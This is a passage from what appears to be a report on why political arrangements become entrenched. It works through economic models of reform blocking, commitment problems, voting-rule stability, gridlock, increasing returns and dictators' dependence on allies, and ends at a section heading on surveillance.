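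For two partners with uniform valuations, efficient dissolution is possible if the squares of their shares add up to no more than 2/3, so the larger partner can own up to about 79%. The simple auction works only up to 57.7%, because it treats both partners as if they owned half. Above 57.7%, the larger partner needs a separate payment before the bidding. The largest share can reach 82% with 20 partners and 88% with 200.

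Concentrated control is therefore itself a cause of entrenchment. A ruler who owns all of an office may fail to reach some worthwhile agreements that two partners with half each would have reached, even if the ruler values the office no more than a partner does.

Applying this result to government, however, raises a problem, because dissolving a partnership leaves one partner with everything. A junta of equals could agree quite easily that one of them should rule alone, but afterwards no voluntary bargain could be relied on to reverse this whenever a reversal was worthwhile. The bargain also leaves out the interests of everyone who held no share of power. A ban on selling power, like the ban on selling votes, protects divided control but also prevents some exchanges that both sides want. Dividing a sole ruler's power would make later bargains easier, but someone would have to force him to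 accept it unless he agreed to a price.

### When a yes vote gives information away

A proposal can also fail because of what people learn from each other's votes. Suppose two factions share an army and split its revenue of 10 equally. A unified command would raise the revenue to 12, but the stronger faction would take command and get 8, leaving 4 for the other. Each faction's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that faction knows it. Both factions must vote for the unified command for it to pass.

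A faction's vote matters only if the other faction also votes yes. If factions ignored this, one of strength 0.6 would see a 60% chance of being the stronger and expect 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, well above 5, and every faction stronger than 0.25 would vote yes. But if only factions above 0.25 vote yes, one that is barely above 0.25 will almost certainly be the weaker and get 4, so it should vote no. This raises the cut-off, and the same then applies to factions just above the new one. No cut-off below 1 is stable, so the reform never passes. Yet before they learned their strengths, both factions would have preferred the unified command, which is worth 6 to each on average.

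Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, call a rule *durable* if people who already have their private information would never unanimously agree to replace it. The equal split resists this particular reform, but it isn't durable, because both factions would accept a rule that guaranteed each of them 6. Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example in which people may unanimously reject a rule even though it is efficient given what they can get each other to reveal. But they show that some efficient rules are durable even when people have private information.

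It also complicates the idea of a Pareto-dominated arrangement. The unified command is better for both factions if judged before either knows its own strength, but worse for one of them if judged afterwards. Holmstrom and Myerson distinguish six concepts of efficiency according to when one judges people's welfare and whether one accounts for their incentives to lie. A claim that "everyone would prefer" another constitution can be true under one of these concepts and false under another.

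Agreeing early would remove the block, since both factions would vote for the unified command before they learned their strengths. Likewise, the office-holder and the reformers would both accept the court's compulsory procedure before learning their valuations, because each gains 1/12 on average. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how private information interacts with when people commit to a mechanism. Choosing a rule early is risky, though, because people then also know little about the conditions it will have to meet. Once they learn their positions, those who benefit from a bad rule have a reason to veto its repair.

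### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

So far everyone has known how a change would affect them. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) shows that when some voters don't know this, majority voting can also block a reform that most voters would gain from. Suppose 40 of 100 voters work in industries that a trade reform is certain to help, and each will gain 0.2. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 0.2, by moving into those industries, and 40 will lose 0.2. These 60 voters know the numbers but not which group they will be in, so each expects to lose about 0.067. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. Had it gone ahead, 60 people would have gained and voted to keep it.

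The lost gain can be much larger than this. Suppose 51 voters would gain 5 each and 49 would lose 1 each, but only 49 of the winners know that they will win. The other 51 voters include just two winners, so each expects to lose about 0.76. Even if these 51 voters are rational and not averse to risk, they outvote the other 49 and block a reform worth 206 in total.

Uncertainty can also lead to the opposite mistake. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, everyone votes for a reform that turns out to hurt 70% of them. But those voters find out how the reform affects them and can repeal it, whereas voters who reject a good reform don't learn what it would have done for them and will reject it again. Voters who expect a repeal may also turn down a reform they would have accepted as permanent, because moving to another industry isn't worth the cost if the reform won't last.

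The same asymmetry protects a good reform once it exists. In the first example, the 60 winners now know who they are, so the coalition that would have blocked the reform no longer has a majority. Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments liberalised trade against the wishes of businesses that later became the policy's strongest defenders. These cases fit the model, but Fernandez and Rodrik chose them as the leading cases of liberalisation. A government that can impose a good reform without consent can also impose a bad one.

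Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, disputes that uncertainty favours the status quo in general. In Fernandez and Rodrik's own model, workers have to pay part of the cost of changing industries before they learn the rest. Some vote for a reform they would have opposed had they known the full cost. Once they have moved, they vote to keep it because they can't recover what they spent. Uncertainty can also stop harmful reforms. If 51 people gain 1 each and 49 lose 5 each, an informed majority passes the measure. If no one knows which group they will be in, each person has an expected loss of 1.94 and votes against it. Better information would therefore help some good reforms pass, but also some bad ones.

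Compensation could help if it were credible. The 60 winners in the first example gain 12 between them, enough to cover the losers' 8, but after the reform the same 60 could vote to stop paying. The sums are often large, too. Rodrik estimates that, with reasonable values, removing a 50% import tariff shifts five pesos between groups for every peso of efficiency gained. In a severe crisis, a government can lower this ratio by packaging the trade reform with measures that stop ruinous inflation, because ending the crisis benefits nearly everyone. Rodrik thinks this helps explain why Latin American interest groups accepted trade reforms they had long resisted. A government could also attach a harmful measure to the same package.

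A compulsory trial, followed by a vote, would show people how the reform affects them without making it permanent by decree. But the trial has to last long enough for people to change jobs, learn new skills and move house. By then, as in Ciccone's account, some of them will vote to keep the reform only because they have already adapted to it.

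## Who may change the rules, and why they decline to

The reforms in the last section failed because people could hide what a change was worth to them, but the commitment problem from the first section can block a reform even when nobody can hide anything. Suppose the republic yields 15 in total, or 5 for each player, and the citizens and the former ruler promise the elite 12 of it in every period. The elite get 11 under the council, so they would gain if the promise were kept, but they would be left with 5 if the payments stopped.

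### Promises that no one can enforce

The *political Coase theorem* applies Coase's idea from the last section to government policy. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that it fails mainly because those in power can't bind themselves to keep their promises. A court can make a company keep a contract, but nobody can enforce a promise made by those who control the state, since they also control the courts and the police.

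If the other two paid the elite everything in advance, the elite would not need to trust them. At a discount factor of 0.9, the council is worth 110 to the elite, and opening the government without any later payments is worth 11 + 0.9 × 50 = 56, so the other two would have to pay it 54 upfront. The republic would be worth that much to them, but under the council they get only 1 per period between them. They would have to borrow the rest, and lenders would be reluctant because the new republic could refuse to repay them too.

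The promise becomes credible if the elite can take power back. Suppose they can restore the council one period after the payments stop. Stopping then gives the other two 10 instead of 3 for one period, and 1 instead of 3 in every later period, so they keep paying if their discount factor is at least 7/9. The elite can therefore accept opening the government if they are able to reverse it, but refuse if they would lose that power for good.

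*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, supports the general idea. Groups reached better social outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power.

A group that expects to grow weaker may not only refuse a deal but start a war. Suppose the elite have an 80% chance of winning a civil war today, but only a 30% chance from the next period on. War destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner keeps the rest for ever. If there is 1 to divide each period and the discount factor is 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10 today, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to the elite. If they wait, the citizens need to offer them only what a war next period would bring, which is 2.4 then, or 2.16 today. Even if the citizens also give up all of this period's 1, waiting is worth only 3.16, so the elite fight. A permanent 70–30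 split would have given the elite 7 and the citizens 3, compared with 6.4 and 1.6 from war, but the citizens can't commit today to accepting 30% once they are strong.

### Refusing a good step because of the next one

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) builds a general theory of why groups that can change the rules decline to. In its model, each state determines what everyone gets and which groups can replace it with another state. A monarchy with two groups illustrates the consequences.

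| State | Elite | Middle class | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | 2 | 0 | Elite |
| Constitutional monarchy | 3 | 2 | Middle class |
| Democracy | 0 | 3 | Middle class |

Both groups prefer constitutional monarchy to absolutism, perhaps partly because merchants invest more when the king can't seize their property, and the elite share in the proceeds. But constitutional monarchy also gives the middle class the power to introduce democracy, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. The middle class will therefore do so at the first opportunity, however patient it is.

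If the elite take the first step away from absolutism, they get 3 for one period and nothing afterwards. If they keep absolutism, they get 2 in every period, which is worth 2/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Keeping it is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. An elite with a lower discount factor would reform, but almost any elite would be patient enough not to, so absolutism persists although both groups would prefer the middle arrangement.

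The middle class would gladly promise to stop at the constitutional monarchy, where its payoff is 2 rather than the 0 it gets under absolutism. The elite rightly don't believe this promise.

For larger problems, Acemoglu and colleagues give a procedure that finds the stable states when players are patient. It needs some assumptions about power and preferences:

- A group that can change a state can still do so if more people join it, and two groups with no members in common can't both have this power in the same state.
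- No chain of changes leads back to its start, where each change is one that a group with the power to make it would prefer to staying put.
- When a group with power over some state compares the alternatives to it, those comparisons don't run in a circle either.

The second and third are the *acyclicity* conditions. Together they make it possible to list the states in an order such that no group in control of a state wants to move to one further down. The procedure works through the list from the top. The first state is stable because no group able to leave it wants to. Each later state is stable unless a group with the power to change it prefers a state already found to be stable. In that case, society moves to the preferred stable state that no controlling group would trade for another such state.

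In the monarchy example, the procedure checks democracy first, which is stable because the middle class has no better option. It then checks constitutional monarchy, which is unstable because the middle class would leave it for democracy. It checks absolutism last. Absolutism is stable because the only stable alternative is democracy, which the elite like less. The elite do prefer constitutional monarchy to absolutism, so the procedure would wrongly classify absolutism as unstable if it counted unstable alternatives too.

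The procedure gives a different answer for the autocracy in the first section, where the elite and the citizens can remove the ruler together. If we ignore the ruler's option of resigning, the procedure predicts that the elite and the citizens move to the republic at once, because both prefer it and it is stable. In the original game, they might obey forever because neither could be sure the other would help remove the ruler. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory covers arrangements that survive because no group able to change them wants the consequences, but not those that survive because the group that could change them can't coordinate.

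### What makes an arrangement stable

Acemoglu and colleagues draw two general lessons. An arrangement is stable because the alternatives that enough people prefer are unstable, and people often resist efficient changes because of the further changes those would bring. So it can be misleading to judge how secure a regime is by counting the people who would like something better, because the count leaves out what would happen after they got it.

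The elite can become willing to give up absolutism if democracy would lead to a regime that is worse for the middle class. Suppose democracy gives power to the workers, who replace it with a workers' state in which the middle class gets 1 and the elite still get nothing. The middle class then chooses between 2 in every period under the constitutional monarchy and 3 for one period followed by 1 forever. It keeps the constitutional monarchy if its discount factor is at least 1/2. The elite can then safely give up absolutism, because the constitutional monarchy is stable.

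Greater patience can therefore either keep the country in absolutism or help it leave. If everyone's discount factor is below 1/3, the country moves through all four states to the last. Between 1/3 and 1/2, it is stuck in absolutism. From 1/2 upwards, it settles in the constitutional monarchy. In the three-state version, patience entrenched the bad arrangement because only the elite had anything to fear from the next step.

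Fear of the next step can also protect shared power. Acemoglu and colleagues apply their framework to ruling coalitions. As a simple case, suppose a junta has three officers, with strengths 3, 4 and 5, who share revenue in proportion to strength. Any group with more than half the total strength of those still in power can expel the rest, so any two officers could expel the third and divide his share. But the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining strength and would expel the weaker. The weaker officer expects this and refuses to join the plot if he values future revenue enough. For example, if the officer of strength 3 plots with the officer of strength 4, he gets 3/7 of the revenue for one period and nothing later. If he stays loyal, he gets 1/4 in every period, so he stays loyal if his discount factor is at least 5/12.

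The junta is stable only while it has all three members. If one dies, the stronger of the remaining two expels the weaker and rules alone. No one in the model can then remove him, so his dictatorship is an absorbing state.

### Guarantees, shocks and circles

Giving the elite a veto over any move to democracy would solve the problem in the original monarchy. The elite would adopt a constitutional monarchy at once, because the middle class could no longer replace it without the elite's consent. Both groups would gain, but the veto would keep the country from becoming a democracy for as long as it lasted.

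Real guarantees sometimes fail, so suppose the veto has a chance *q* of breaking down in each period, which leads to democracy. The elite accept the constitutional monarchy if *q* is at most (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| Elite's discount factor | Highest acceptable chance of failure per period | Average life of such a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 periods |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 18 periods |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 198 periods |
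| 0.999 | 0.05% | 1,998 periods |

A very patient elite will thus give up one lasting arrangement only for another that is nearly permanent. This is somewhat discouraging for anyone who hopes to bargain a ruler out of power while keeping later arrangements open to change. A guarantee with an end date can also work if it lasts long enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, the elite would accept a veto certain to last exactly eleven periods, but not one that lasted ten.

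Shocks change the bargain by making the present arrangement less secure. Suppose that in each period of absolutism there is a 5% chance that a lost war brings the middle class to power, that the middle class would then move directly to democracy, and that constitutional monarchy would remove this risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, the elite would accept a veto with up to a 13% chance of failing per period, compared with 5.6% without the threat of war. With no veto at all, they would agree to reform only if the risk of losing a war were above 63% per period. A moderate threat therefore makes rulers accept weaker guarantees, but they still need some guarantee. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (2015), by the same three economists, extends the theory to shocks that shift power and preferences.

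Shocks can also make a governing arrangement more permanent, as the death in the junta did. The effect depends on which group has power afterwards and whether it has reason to fear the next change. A later section covers groups that spend resources to shift power deliberately.

Acyclicity is a stronger assumption than it may look. Suppose three equal factions decide by majority among three constitutions, X, Y and Z. The first faction ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two factions prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever constitution is in place, a majority wants to replace it, so the list has no first state and the procedure can't begin. The outcome will depend on details such as who makes the proposals.

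Circles like this arise easily when people divide a fixed sum, because two factions can always gain by taking from the third. They are less likely when the arrangements can be ordered, such as from a narrower to a wider right to vote, and people's preferences follow that order. A society caught in a circle may be unable to leave it, but it isn't locked into any one of the three constitutions.

### Voting on the voting rule

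In the monarchy, the elite and the middle class could make any change they wanted. Many constitutions instead require a certain number of votes for a change, and the voters can also change that number. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under the rule itself. They call a rule that requires *s* votes for a change *self-stable* when fewer than *s* people prefer any one alternative to it.

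In one example, ten people will vote on a proposal they haven't seen yet, and they must first decide how many votes it will need to pass. Four are cautious, and each has a 1% chance of supporting it. The other six are reformers, each with a 99% chance. Each person gets a payoff of 1 if the decision goes their way and 0 if it doesn't.

For each possible number of supporters, a reformer can ask whether he would probably be among them. If four people support the proposal, they are almost certainly four of the six reformers. His chance of being among the four is nearly 2/3, so he wants the proposal to pass. With three supporters, his chance is just under 1/2, so he wants it to fail. His ideal number of required votes is therefore four. The same reasoning gives eight for a cautious voter.

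| Votes needed | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | All ten voters prefer 4 |
| 4 | The four cautious voters have enough votes to raise it |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers have enough votes to lower it to 4 |
| 7 or 8 | No group that wants a change has enough votes |
| 9 or 10 | All ten voters prefer 8 |

Only 7 and 8 are self-stable. Ordinary majority rule, which needs 6 votes here, isn't, and neither is unanimity.

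The definition takes only one change of rule into account, however. If the reformers lower the number from 6 to 4, they give the four cautious voters the power to raise it to 8, and the reformers could never lower it again. Patient reformers would foresee this. They would still replace majority rule, but they would stop at 5, the lowest number that the cautious voters can't change alone. A rule of 5 would then last even though it isn't self-stable, for the same reason that absolutism lasted in the monarchy.

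Barberà and Jackson also find that some groups have no self-stable rule. In one example, three of five voters want a proposal to need 2 votes, the fourth wants 3 and the fifth wants 4. If the number is 2, the fourth and fifth voters can raise it to 3, and then the first three can lower it to 2 again. But if all voters are equally likely to support a proposal, they all favour majority rule, even if each has only a 1% chance of wanting any change. This is because, whatever the split, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side.

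Constitutions often avoid this instability with one rule for ordinary decisions and a stricter one for amendments. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule will never be replaced if changing it takes unanimity. Majority rule also gives the highest total payoff in their model, so its permanence is beneficial, but this depends on everyone having equal stakes. In the previous section's assembly, the winners gained three times as much as the losers lost, and majority rule rejected most worthwhile reforms.

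Unanimity protects worse rules equally well. Among the ten voters, it would preserve any requirement from 4 to 8 votes, because every change within that range hurts someone. A two-thirds requirement is also weaker than it sounds. In another example, Barberà and Jackson have 5 cautious voters and 11 reformers. The reformers make up just over two thirds of the voters, so they can replace majority rule with their favourite rule, which needs only 6 votes to pass a proposal. The 5 cautious voters can never reverse that change.

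An entrenched rule is only as hard to change as the easiest procedure for changing it. California used to require a two-thirds vote for local school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by ballot initiative with a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% with only 53.4% of the vote. The United States Senate requires 67 votes out of 100 to end debate on a change to its standing rules. In 2013 and 2017, simple majorities avoided that threshold by voting to reinterpret the existing rules, so that ending debate on nominations no longer took 60 votes.

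### A policy that stays until someone replaces it

Laws can become entrenched without a special amendment rule, because most stay in force until a legislature replaces them. Today's decision therefore also determines what happens if the parties disagree tomorrow. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) shows that this effect can prevent even changes that everyone currently wants.

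Suppose two parties, liberals and conservatives, must both agree to any change between high and low public spending. In normal times (80% of periods), liberals gain 1 from high spending and conservatives gain 1 from low spending. In recessions (10%), both gain 2 from high spending, and in booms (10%), both gain 2 from low spending. Past conditions don't affect which comes next.

If spending is low when a recession comes, the conservatives would gain 2 by agreeing to raise it, but the liberals would then refuse to lower it in normal times. Even if both parties cooperate in every later recession and boom, having high spending next period lowers the conservatives' payoff by 0.8/(1 − 0.8δ) on average. At a discount factor δ of 0.9, that loss is equivalent to losing 2.6 today, which is more than the 2 they would gain, so they vote no. The liberals have the same reason to refuse cuts in a boom.

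Once both parties behave like this, each has more to fear from the other. High spending would last for ever, so the conservatives' loss rises to 7.2. Spending never changes again, and if it is low, both parties lose 2 in every recession. Cooperation and gridlock are both equilibria when the discount factor is between about 0.71 and 0.83. Above that range, the parties can't sustain cooperation.

Dziuda and Loeper find the same feedback in a much more general model. Each party defends the policy it would want in a disagreement, even if it prefers the other policy on average. This makes the parties disagree more often, so a policy is likely to last longer and each party has even more reason to defend its favourite. In the published version (2016), they show that sufficiently patient players can reach complete gridlock even if their preferences are arbitrarily similar. The members of a deadlocked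 parliament therefore may not want very different things.

This differs from the commitment problem in the monarchy because a change moves the default but leaves everyone's right to decide intact. Where each side has a veto, moving the default is enough to make a useful temporary measure dangerous.

A *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, can keep today's policy from becoming tomorrow's default. If spending returns to low after every period, the conservatives can support an increase in a recession without worrying about reversing it later. Parliament already has to renew the United Kingdom's income tax every year. Dziuda and Loeper find that a fixed default raises total welfare when the shocks affecting both sides are temporary and don't recur. When they do recur, the default may have to change with conditions, as it does for pensions that rise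 with inflation. Someone still has to choose the default, though, and the side that likes it will rarely need to bargain.

Simple majority rule also removes the bias in their model, because one decisive voter can change the policy at any time and has no reason to defend it in advance. Extra vetoes make the bias worse, as do some attempts to favour one policy. For example, the United States Congress requires more votes for certain measures that increase the deficit than for those that reduce it. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that this can hinder deficit reduction, because members know a cut would be hard to reverse.

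### Clauses that no one may amend

Article V of the United States Constitution normally requires two thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment and three quarters of the states to ratify it. Thirteen of the fifty states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the population. Article V also contains two stronger guarantees. No state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and until 1808 no amendment could affect the clauses protecting the import of slaves. The second guarantee had an end date, like the eleven-period veto in the monarchy.

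Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their participation in legislation, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Parliament can't change these even by a unanimous vote. But under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses if a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

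A clause that no one may legally amend has a legal exit rate of zero, but the political order it belongs to can still end through a coup, revolution or conquest, or because officials ignore its rules. An order can also be secure while its constitution changes often. The Soviet Union adopted new constitutions in 1936 and 1977, and the Communist Party stayed in power each time. In this report's terms, a clause contributes to lock-in only if no one is able to break it or the people who are able choose not to. A later section examines how long constitutions and regimes have lasted.

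An unamendable clause can still influence what people do. In Weingast's model, citizens need a clear public limit to know when to resist a ruler together, and a clause like Article 79(3) provides one that no legal procedure can change. Judges, soldiers and voters can all recognise an attempt to abolish elections as a breach, even if the government has a large majority.

Blocking legal change may also make illegal change more likely. Suppose an order has a 2% chance per year of ending by amendment and a 0.2% chance of ending by force. If a ban on amendments raises the chance of force to 1%, the order lasts about 100 years on average instead of 45, but it always ends by force rather than one time in eleven. These figures are invented, and the effect of a ban would depend on how badly people wanted the change and whether they had other ways to pursue it.

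The case for entrenching a rule is strongest when the rule protects people's ability to change other things. If 51% of voters could abolish elections, they could deprive every later majority of a choice. Entrenching elections, free speech and the right to organise prevents this while leaving taxes, borders and most laws open to change. Entrenching a particular policy, or a particular group's hold on office, takes choices away from later majorities. The elite's veto in the monarchy falls somewhere between the two. It makes the elite and the middle class better off than they were under absolutism, and it may be the only way to get the elite to give up absolutism, but it also denies the middle class a democracy.

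A guarantee meant to solve a commitment problem can be terrible for people who have no part in the bargain. In March 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters wanted to reassure slaveholders, who feared what a growing northern majority would do. Enslaved people had no vote on the amendment, though it would have settled their future. Seven states had already left the Union, and too few of the others ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

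## Power used to keep power

In the monarchy of the last section, the rules determined how much power each group had, and no group could use what it had to get more. Real governments can use their power to gain more. Taxes pay for soldiers who help collect more taxes, and a party that appoints the judges may win its later lawsuits. How far this feedback goes depends on how steeply a group's chance of gaining more power rises with the power it already has.

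### Drawing from an urn

Suppose two factions each hold one government office, and the state creates new offices one at a time. Each new office goes to a faction with a probability equal to its current share of offices. Mathematicians call this process *Pólya's urn*, because it works like drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. Once there are 100 offices, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is about a 20% chance that one faction holds at least 90.

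The shares then settle, because each new office changes them less than the one before. A faction with 7 of the first 10 offices could easily end up with anything from 45% to 90% of them, but one with 700 of the first 1,000 will almost certainly end up with between 65% and 75%. The final shares are random, and both factions keep gaining offices for ever.

Now suppose each faction's chance of getting the next office is proportional to the *square* of the number of offices it holds. A faction with 9 offices out of 10 gets the next one with probability 81/82, or 98.8%, instead of 90%. There is an 89% chance that the other faction never gets another office. If each faction starts with one office, there is a 54% chance that whichever gets the first new office also gets all the later ones. From some point on, one faction is certain to get every new office.

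To see why, imagine that each faction gains offices independently. A faction with *k* offices waits a random, exponentially distributed time for the next one, averaging 1/*k*² years. Each faction's chance of gaining the next office is then proportional to the square of the number it holds, as required. The average wait for infinitely many offices is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., or about 1.64 years, so each faction would gain infinitely many in a finite time. One faction gets there first, when the other has only finitely many. If the waits average 1/*k* years instead, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so neither faction gets there and both keep gaining offices.

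The urn's main weakness as a model of politics is that it only adds balls, while factions also lose offices, sometimes all of them at once.

### Technologies and the dispute over QWERTY

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses this kind of feedback to explain how one technology can take over a market. In a simple version, half of all buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth slightly less than 10 extra users. Once either technology leads by 10, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, so its lead grows forever. Either technology can win, and it takes 100 buyers on average for one to reach a lead of 10.

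Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the efficient choice, that it can't be predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. Buyers who try to predict what later buyers will choose can make the problem worse.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that there is little good evidence of markets stuck with a clearly inferior technology. IIASA, the research institute in Austria that published Arthur's first version, presents the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape as inferior technologies that won. But in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that much of the case for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from a poorly controlled wartime Navy study, and that a later government test found no advantage in retraining typists. VHS tapes could record for longer than Beta tapes, which mattered to buyers. More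 generally, if the benefits of switching exceeded the costs, someone could make money by organising the switch.

Defenders of Arthur's approach, such as the economic historian Paul David, reply that early accidents can determine an outcome whether or not it is inferior. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more of its neighbours use them. The student groups described earlier, which got stuck at the lowest number, also show that a plainly inferior equilibrium can persist when everyone knows the payoffs.

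The critics seem right that the famous cases are weak, but their argument about profit is much less reassuring for governments than for keyboards. A firm with a better keyboard can subsidise its first users and recover the money later, while people who want a better government have to bargain with a ruler who can hide what he needs and break his promises.

### Losing the constitution and keeping the policy

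Increasing-returns accounts like Arthur's explain why things stay the same. Acemoglu and James Robinson pointed out in 2006 that these accounts don't explain why a country's economic institutions sometimes persist when its political ones change. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains this by separating *formal power*, which comes from law or office, from *actual power*, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation.

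Suppose ten landowning families want low farm wages and a thousand workers want competitive ones. In each period, the families can spend money on bribes, party machines or armed gangs. They win if their spending at least matches the workers' strength, which varies with how well the workers happen to organise. The winners set wages for that period and choose the constitution for the next.

Winning is worth 10 to each family, counting its effect on later periods. Each family therefore keeps spending until another unit would raise the chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points. Suppose that under a dictatorship they stop at a total of 3, which gives them an 80% chance of winning. A democratic constitution then adds 2 to the workers' strength. The families respond by spending a total of 5, which restores their lead over the workers and their 80% chance. Each family now spends 0.5 instead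 of 0.3, and low wages are as likely as before.

The workers could spend money too, but a worker who gains only 0.1 from competitive wages wouldn't pay a whole unit even to guarantee victory. The thousand workers together have about as much at stake as the ten families, but the families spend more because each has a much larger stake.

The exact offset depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
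|---|---|
| The elite are few compared with the citizens | The citizens may be the ones who invest in power |
| Control is worth a lot to each member of the elite | The elite may give up under democracy, which then becomes permanent |
| Money buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship | Democracy does make pro-elite policy less likely |
| Each further unit of influence costs the same | The offset is only partial |

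Strengthening democracy a little can backfire, because the families then have more to lose from it, so they try harder to avoid it and win slightly more often. A large enough advantage for the workers can make the families stop spending, and democracy is then an absorbing state. But Acemoglu and Robinson show that the older pattern, in which the families keep spending, may still be an equilibrium under the same conditions, so whether democracy lasts can depend on what people expect. Low wages are also more likely when the families are more patient (have a higher discount factor), because they invest partly for future benefits.

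Acemoglu and Robinson then suppose that abolishing a democracy takes more power than controlling its economic policy. In what they call *captured democracy*, the country can remain democratic for a long time while the families usually set wages. The families may even keep wages low more often than under a dictatorship, because they also spend to bring the dictatorship back, though this result depends on the shape of the random fluctuations in the workers' strength. The citizens still keep the constitution if it gives them enough other benefits, such as public services.

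The main historical example is the American South. Slavery ended with the Civil War and former slaves gained the vote, yet large plantations with badly paid, uneducated workers survived. Landowners and their allies limited workers' ability to move, and used intimidation and lynching. The region remained relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century. The case supports the general argument better than the exact offset, because southern states also took the vote away from most black citizens, which reversed much of the change in formal power. Acemoglu and Robinson also acknowledge that democratisation led to important policy changes in nineteenth-century Britain.

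By this reasoning, a constitutional reform is more likely to succeed if it comes with measures that make influence harder to buy, such as preventing local violence, or less worth buying, such as letting workers move freely to other employers.

### Rulers and the people who can remove them

A ruler's allies help him against everyone else, but they may also be the people best placed to overthrow him. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who can use his position to take power from his ruling coalition. The coalition's members threaten a coup to deter him. Svolik calls the dictatorship *contested* while this threat is credible, and the dictator *established* once he has taken so much power that his allies can no longer threaten him.

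Suppose a dictator must complete three steps to become established, such as replacing a general or taking over a ministry's budget. He attempts one each year, and each time there is a 30% chance that his allies find out and remove him. About 34% of dictators get through all three years, after which they can lose power only in ways other than a coup by allies. A few lucky years can determine whether someone rules briefly or for life, and Svolik argues that the theory accounts for the large variation in how long dictators last.

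In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that legislatures and parties help dictatorships survive by letting dictators share power with their allies, but only if those allies could credibly rebel. The threat is often real. Svolik found that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military (cited in a survey by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016).

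Myerson shows why a ruler might want allies who can remove him. In his example, the ruler of an island collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. Each side brings captains to the battle, and its chance of winning is proportional to its number of captains raised to the power 1.5, rather than squared as in the urn. Fighting costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, a captain will fight only if he expects at least 2.5 a year for as long as his leader rules, so the ruler has to promise his captains 75 of the 90 he collects each year.

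Once the leader has won, he is tempted to keep all the income. With future income discounted at 5% a year, paying the captains and keeping 15 a year is worth 100. If he pays no one, he gets 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, which is worth 360. In what Myerson calls a *weak court*, the captains can meet, learn that he has cheated, and desert him at the next battle, but this isn't enough to deter him. In a *strong court*, they can bring him down at once, which reduces the value of cheating from 360 to nothing.

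| Ruler | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|
| Absolute, with captains who don't communicate | 12 captains |
| With a weak court | 16 captains |
| With a strong court | 38 captains |

Competition pushes each side's force up to 30 captains, and only a ruler with a strong court can recruit supporters against a force that large. He loses half of his battles, so he loses power at a rate of 10% a year and rules for ten years on average. A ruler without supporters would fall to the first challenger, after five years on average. The court, which could remove the ruler but never has to in equilibrium, therefore doubles his expected reign.

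Rarer challenges make a ruler's promises to pay his captains even harder to believe. If a challenger came only once in 200 years, Myerson's formulas give an equilibrium force of about 124 captains, because victory would be worth more. But a ruler with a weak court couldn't recruit anyone against a force of more than about 8, because he could withhold the captains' wages and keep the money for so long before the next challenge.

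Myerson's court can still remove the ruler after he has won, whereas the danger in Svolik's model is that the ruler may weaken his allies until they can no longer remove him. Even a strong court protects only the ruler's active supporters. The captains take most of the island's revenue, and no one else has a say in how the ruler behaves.

In both models, the exit rate stays above zero because the ruler needs other people. The contested dictator needs allies who are strong enough to turn on him, and even an established one still needs soldiers and officials if he faces a foreign invasion or a mass revolt. He will also die. Myerson's ruler needs captains who may lose, and who will fight only if they can punish him. If he could defeat every challenger without them, his exit rate would be zero and he would owe them nothing. (A later section considers whether automated enforcement could put a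 ruler in that position.)

### Surveillance and control of the agenda

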